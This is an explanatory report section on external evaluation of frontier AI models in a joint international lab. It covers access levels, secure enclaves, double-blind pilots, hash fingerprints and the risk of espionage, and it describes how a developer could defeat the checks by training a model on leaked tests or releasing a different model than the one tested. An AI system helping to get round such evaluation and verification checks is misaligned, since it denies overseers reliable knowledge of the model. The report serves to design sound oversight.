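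In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also count questioning earlier checkpoints as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only outputs. A could offer all of this without exposing the weights. But Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access may be appropriate when the decision to release a model depends on the results, as it would in a joint lab.

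The simplest way to provide deep access is a supervised room in A's building. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including escorts, staff screening, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now. States may see foreign inspectors as spies or a threat to sovereignty, and no global authority exists to send them. A joint lab has an advantage because its founders could give inspectors a right of entry in the treaty.

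A supervised room protects A better than it protects B, because whoever owns the computers can watch what the evaluators do on them. If A's engineers saw B's tests, they could train the model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about online access through a developer's own service, where evaluators have only the developer's word that nobody is recording their questions.

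#### Interfaces that keep the weights in place

An interface lets evaluators experiment on the weights without receiving a copy. An evaluator from B might write a short program that records the model's internal activity while it answers a question about B's defence ministry, and perhaps alters that activity to see whether the answer changes. The program would run on A's machines and return only the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. They mention two existing tools, a programming library called NNsight and a research service called the National Deep Inference Fabric. Researchers have mainly used these on models whose weights are already public, so there has been little need for the tools to prevent weight theft.

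Even partial results can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see the probability of each possible next word can work out details of a model's size and design. With enough information about the model's internal activity, they might also reconstruct some of its weights.

Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting how much data can leave the system, which would make copying the whole model very slow. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes. If evaluators could send out one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take:

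2,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years

The limit would do nothing to protect a clever training method, which might fit on a single page.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a record of the software it is running. A and B both check the record before sending anything. A then uploads the weights, and B uploads its questions and testing code. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

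*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this procedure with Britain's AI safety institute and Anthropic. A small public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public biology data stood in for the real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, of which just over one was spent on computing and the rest on preparing and approving the test.

In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) point out that either side could refuse any computation. A joint lab would have to restrict that right to stop A from blocking the tests it feared most.

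In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem of test questions being known in advance to a student seeing an exam early. Singapore's questions were about harmful content in its own national context, which is close to what B would want to test in A's model.

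Secret code was a further difficulty. If B can't read the program that runs A's model, that program might copy B's questions out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google could not fully apply this to Gemini, because replacing all its private software with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the test knowing about this limitation.

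Google also owned the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and Google services helped check the chip's signed record. The design relies on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user, which is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model. In a joint lab, C could host the enclave and each state could check the record itself. All three would still have to trust the chip manufacturer, which might be a company from A.

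The Google pilot used one GPU, while the largest models need many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away. It added that nobody knew how well current chips would resist a determined attack, so the chips might need replacing. The pilot kept the tests secret, but evaluators could only put questions to the model and had no deeper access. For the next few years a joint lab would probably need an enclave for B's secret questions and a supervised room for everything else.

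### Is the tested model the one A releases?

Even a thorough evaluation is of no use if A then releases a different model. A cryptographic hash can reveal the switch. This calculation turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the file's fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and no practical way is known to make another file with the same fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights, so A can safely give the fingerprint to every member state.

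Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine fingerprints with enclaves:

1. An enclave takes the fingerprints of the model, the testing code and the questions, then runs the test.
2. It signs a record that links these fingerprints to the result, and publishes the record.
3. When someone later wants to use the model, another enclave takes its fingerprint again and refuses to run it if the two don't match.

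Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Enclaves on GPUs should avoid most of this. In their paper on the Google pilot, Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent.

A model's fingerprint can change without anyone cheating, because developers often round the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave do the rounding and sign a record linking the two versions. But the versions may behave differently. In the researchers' tests, the rounded model answered 51.4 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the original, though other settings differed too. If C's hospitals use a rounded version, the evaluators should test that version.

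The fingerprint also has to cover the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model, because these affect what it does. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot during a 20-day evaluation. A changed fingerprint would at least alert B's evaluators, who could then decide which tests to repeat. The FAA official who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual had no warning that the system had become more powerful.

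Britain tried to check that telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei ran the same software that had been tested. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes an evaluation centre in Banbury that belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. A board that reported to Britain's National Security Adviser oversaw the centre, which held Huawei's source code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* explains that British officials wanted the centre to show that software built from this code was identical to the software in British networks.

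The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) found progress on this during 2020 but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. Likewise, a matching fingerprint shows that the evaluators' verdict, good or bad, applies to the model in use, but it doesn't make the model safe.

Evaluators can't rebuild an AI model from its training data as easily as software from its source code, because repeating a leading training run could cost billions of dollars. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing separate blocks of the run instead. The developer saves the model's state at certain points, and an inspector reruns the steps between two of them inside an enclave. Different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so the inspector has to accept small discrepancies. B could use this method to check the accuracy of A's logs of the later rounds of training. B would choose the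 blocks itself, because A might otherwise offer only those it had logged accurately.

### What foreign evaluators could take home

A's main objection to deep access will be espionage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four kinds of safety work and argues that rivals could more easily cooperate on ways to verify claims about AI and on shared procedures than on infrastructure or evaluations.

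Evaluation is sensitive because techniques that bring out a model's full ability in a test can also make it more useful outside one. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure their progress. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the model, which a hostile evaluator could use to tamper with it. A could reduce that danger by letting B's evaluators change only a temporary copy of the weights, which the lab would delete afterwards.

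These are expert judgements about rivals such as the United States and China. The members of a joint lab would all use the finished model, so A might worry less about revealing the model's abilities than about revealing how A's staff trained it.

Bucknall and colleagues mention a useful precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft may carry only approved sensors with a fixed resolution, and the state being observed can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. A and B could similarly agree in advance on what their interface would show. A or B might hide a backdoor in the interface, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying people who find weaknesses.

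Evaluators will remember what they learn, whatever interface they use. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. B could bar its evaluators from working on a national AI project for several years. A would find this hard to enforce, but it could refuse to admit B's next evaluators if B broke the rule.

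Whether deep access is worth the risk depends partly on who would suffer from a leak. In the invented example, it raised the chance that the foreign team would bring a fault to light by 0.665 − 0.285 = 0.38. Suppose that the model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, that the lab repairs every fault that comes to light, and that deep access adds two percentage points to the chance of a damaging leak. Let H be the harm from releasing the faulty model and L the harm from the leak. For the lab as a whole, deep access is worthwhile if:

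0.38 × 0.1 × H > 0.02 × L, or H > 0.53L

But A would bear all the harm from the leak and perhaps only a third of the harm from the fault. For A alone, the condition is:

0.38 × 0.1 × H ÷ 3 > 0.02 × L, or H > 1.58L

If the two harms were equal, the lab would gain from deep access but A would still have good reason to refuse it. The founders should therefore settle the question of access in the treaty, and B and C may have to compensate A, for example by paying more of the computing costs.

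### When a member state wants delay

B might want to hold the model back while its own companies catch up, but a fault it reports may still be real. The lab could require B to hand over the full record of the test, including the model's fingerprint and the number of attempts, so that evaluators from C could try to reproduce the result. Charnock and colleagues stress that replication needs lasting access to the same version of the model, so the lab should keep every version that anyone has tested.

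A model can answer the same question differently each time, so C would have to repeat the test often enough. Suppose B says that the model fails in 10 per cent of attempts. If that is true, the chance of C seeing no failures in 50 attempts is only:

0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005

A clean result would then be strong evidence against B's claim. But if B says that the model fails once in 100 attempts, and is right, C would still have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 50. C would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

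Repeating a test can expose an invented fault, but not an exaggerated one. B might find a real but trivial flaw and insist that it made the model too dangerous to release. The lab should agree on grades of severity before testing starts, when nobody knows which state they will favour. It could also let B delay a release for ten working days on its own authority, and for longer only if C reproduced a serious fault. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. If the lab allowed exactly 20, the longest wait without a confirmed serious fault would be:

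20 + 10 = 30 working days, or six weeks

That would be generous by current standards, since outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time reduces false alarms as well as missed faults, because evaluators can rerun a test before reporting a suspicious result. A should therefore be wary of rushing the evaluators.

The lab could shorten the wait by preparing earlier. In the enclave pilots, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time, and a joint lab could negotiate most of these terms once for all its models. B's evaluators could also test checkpoints during training, which would leave them less to do at the end.
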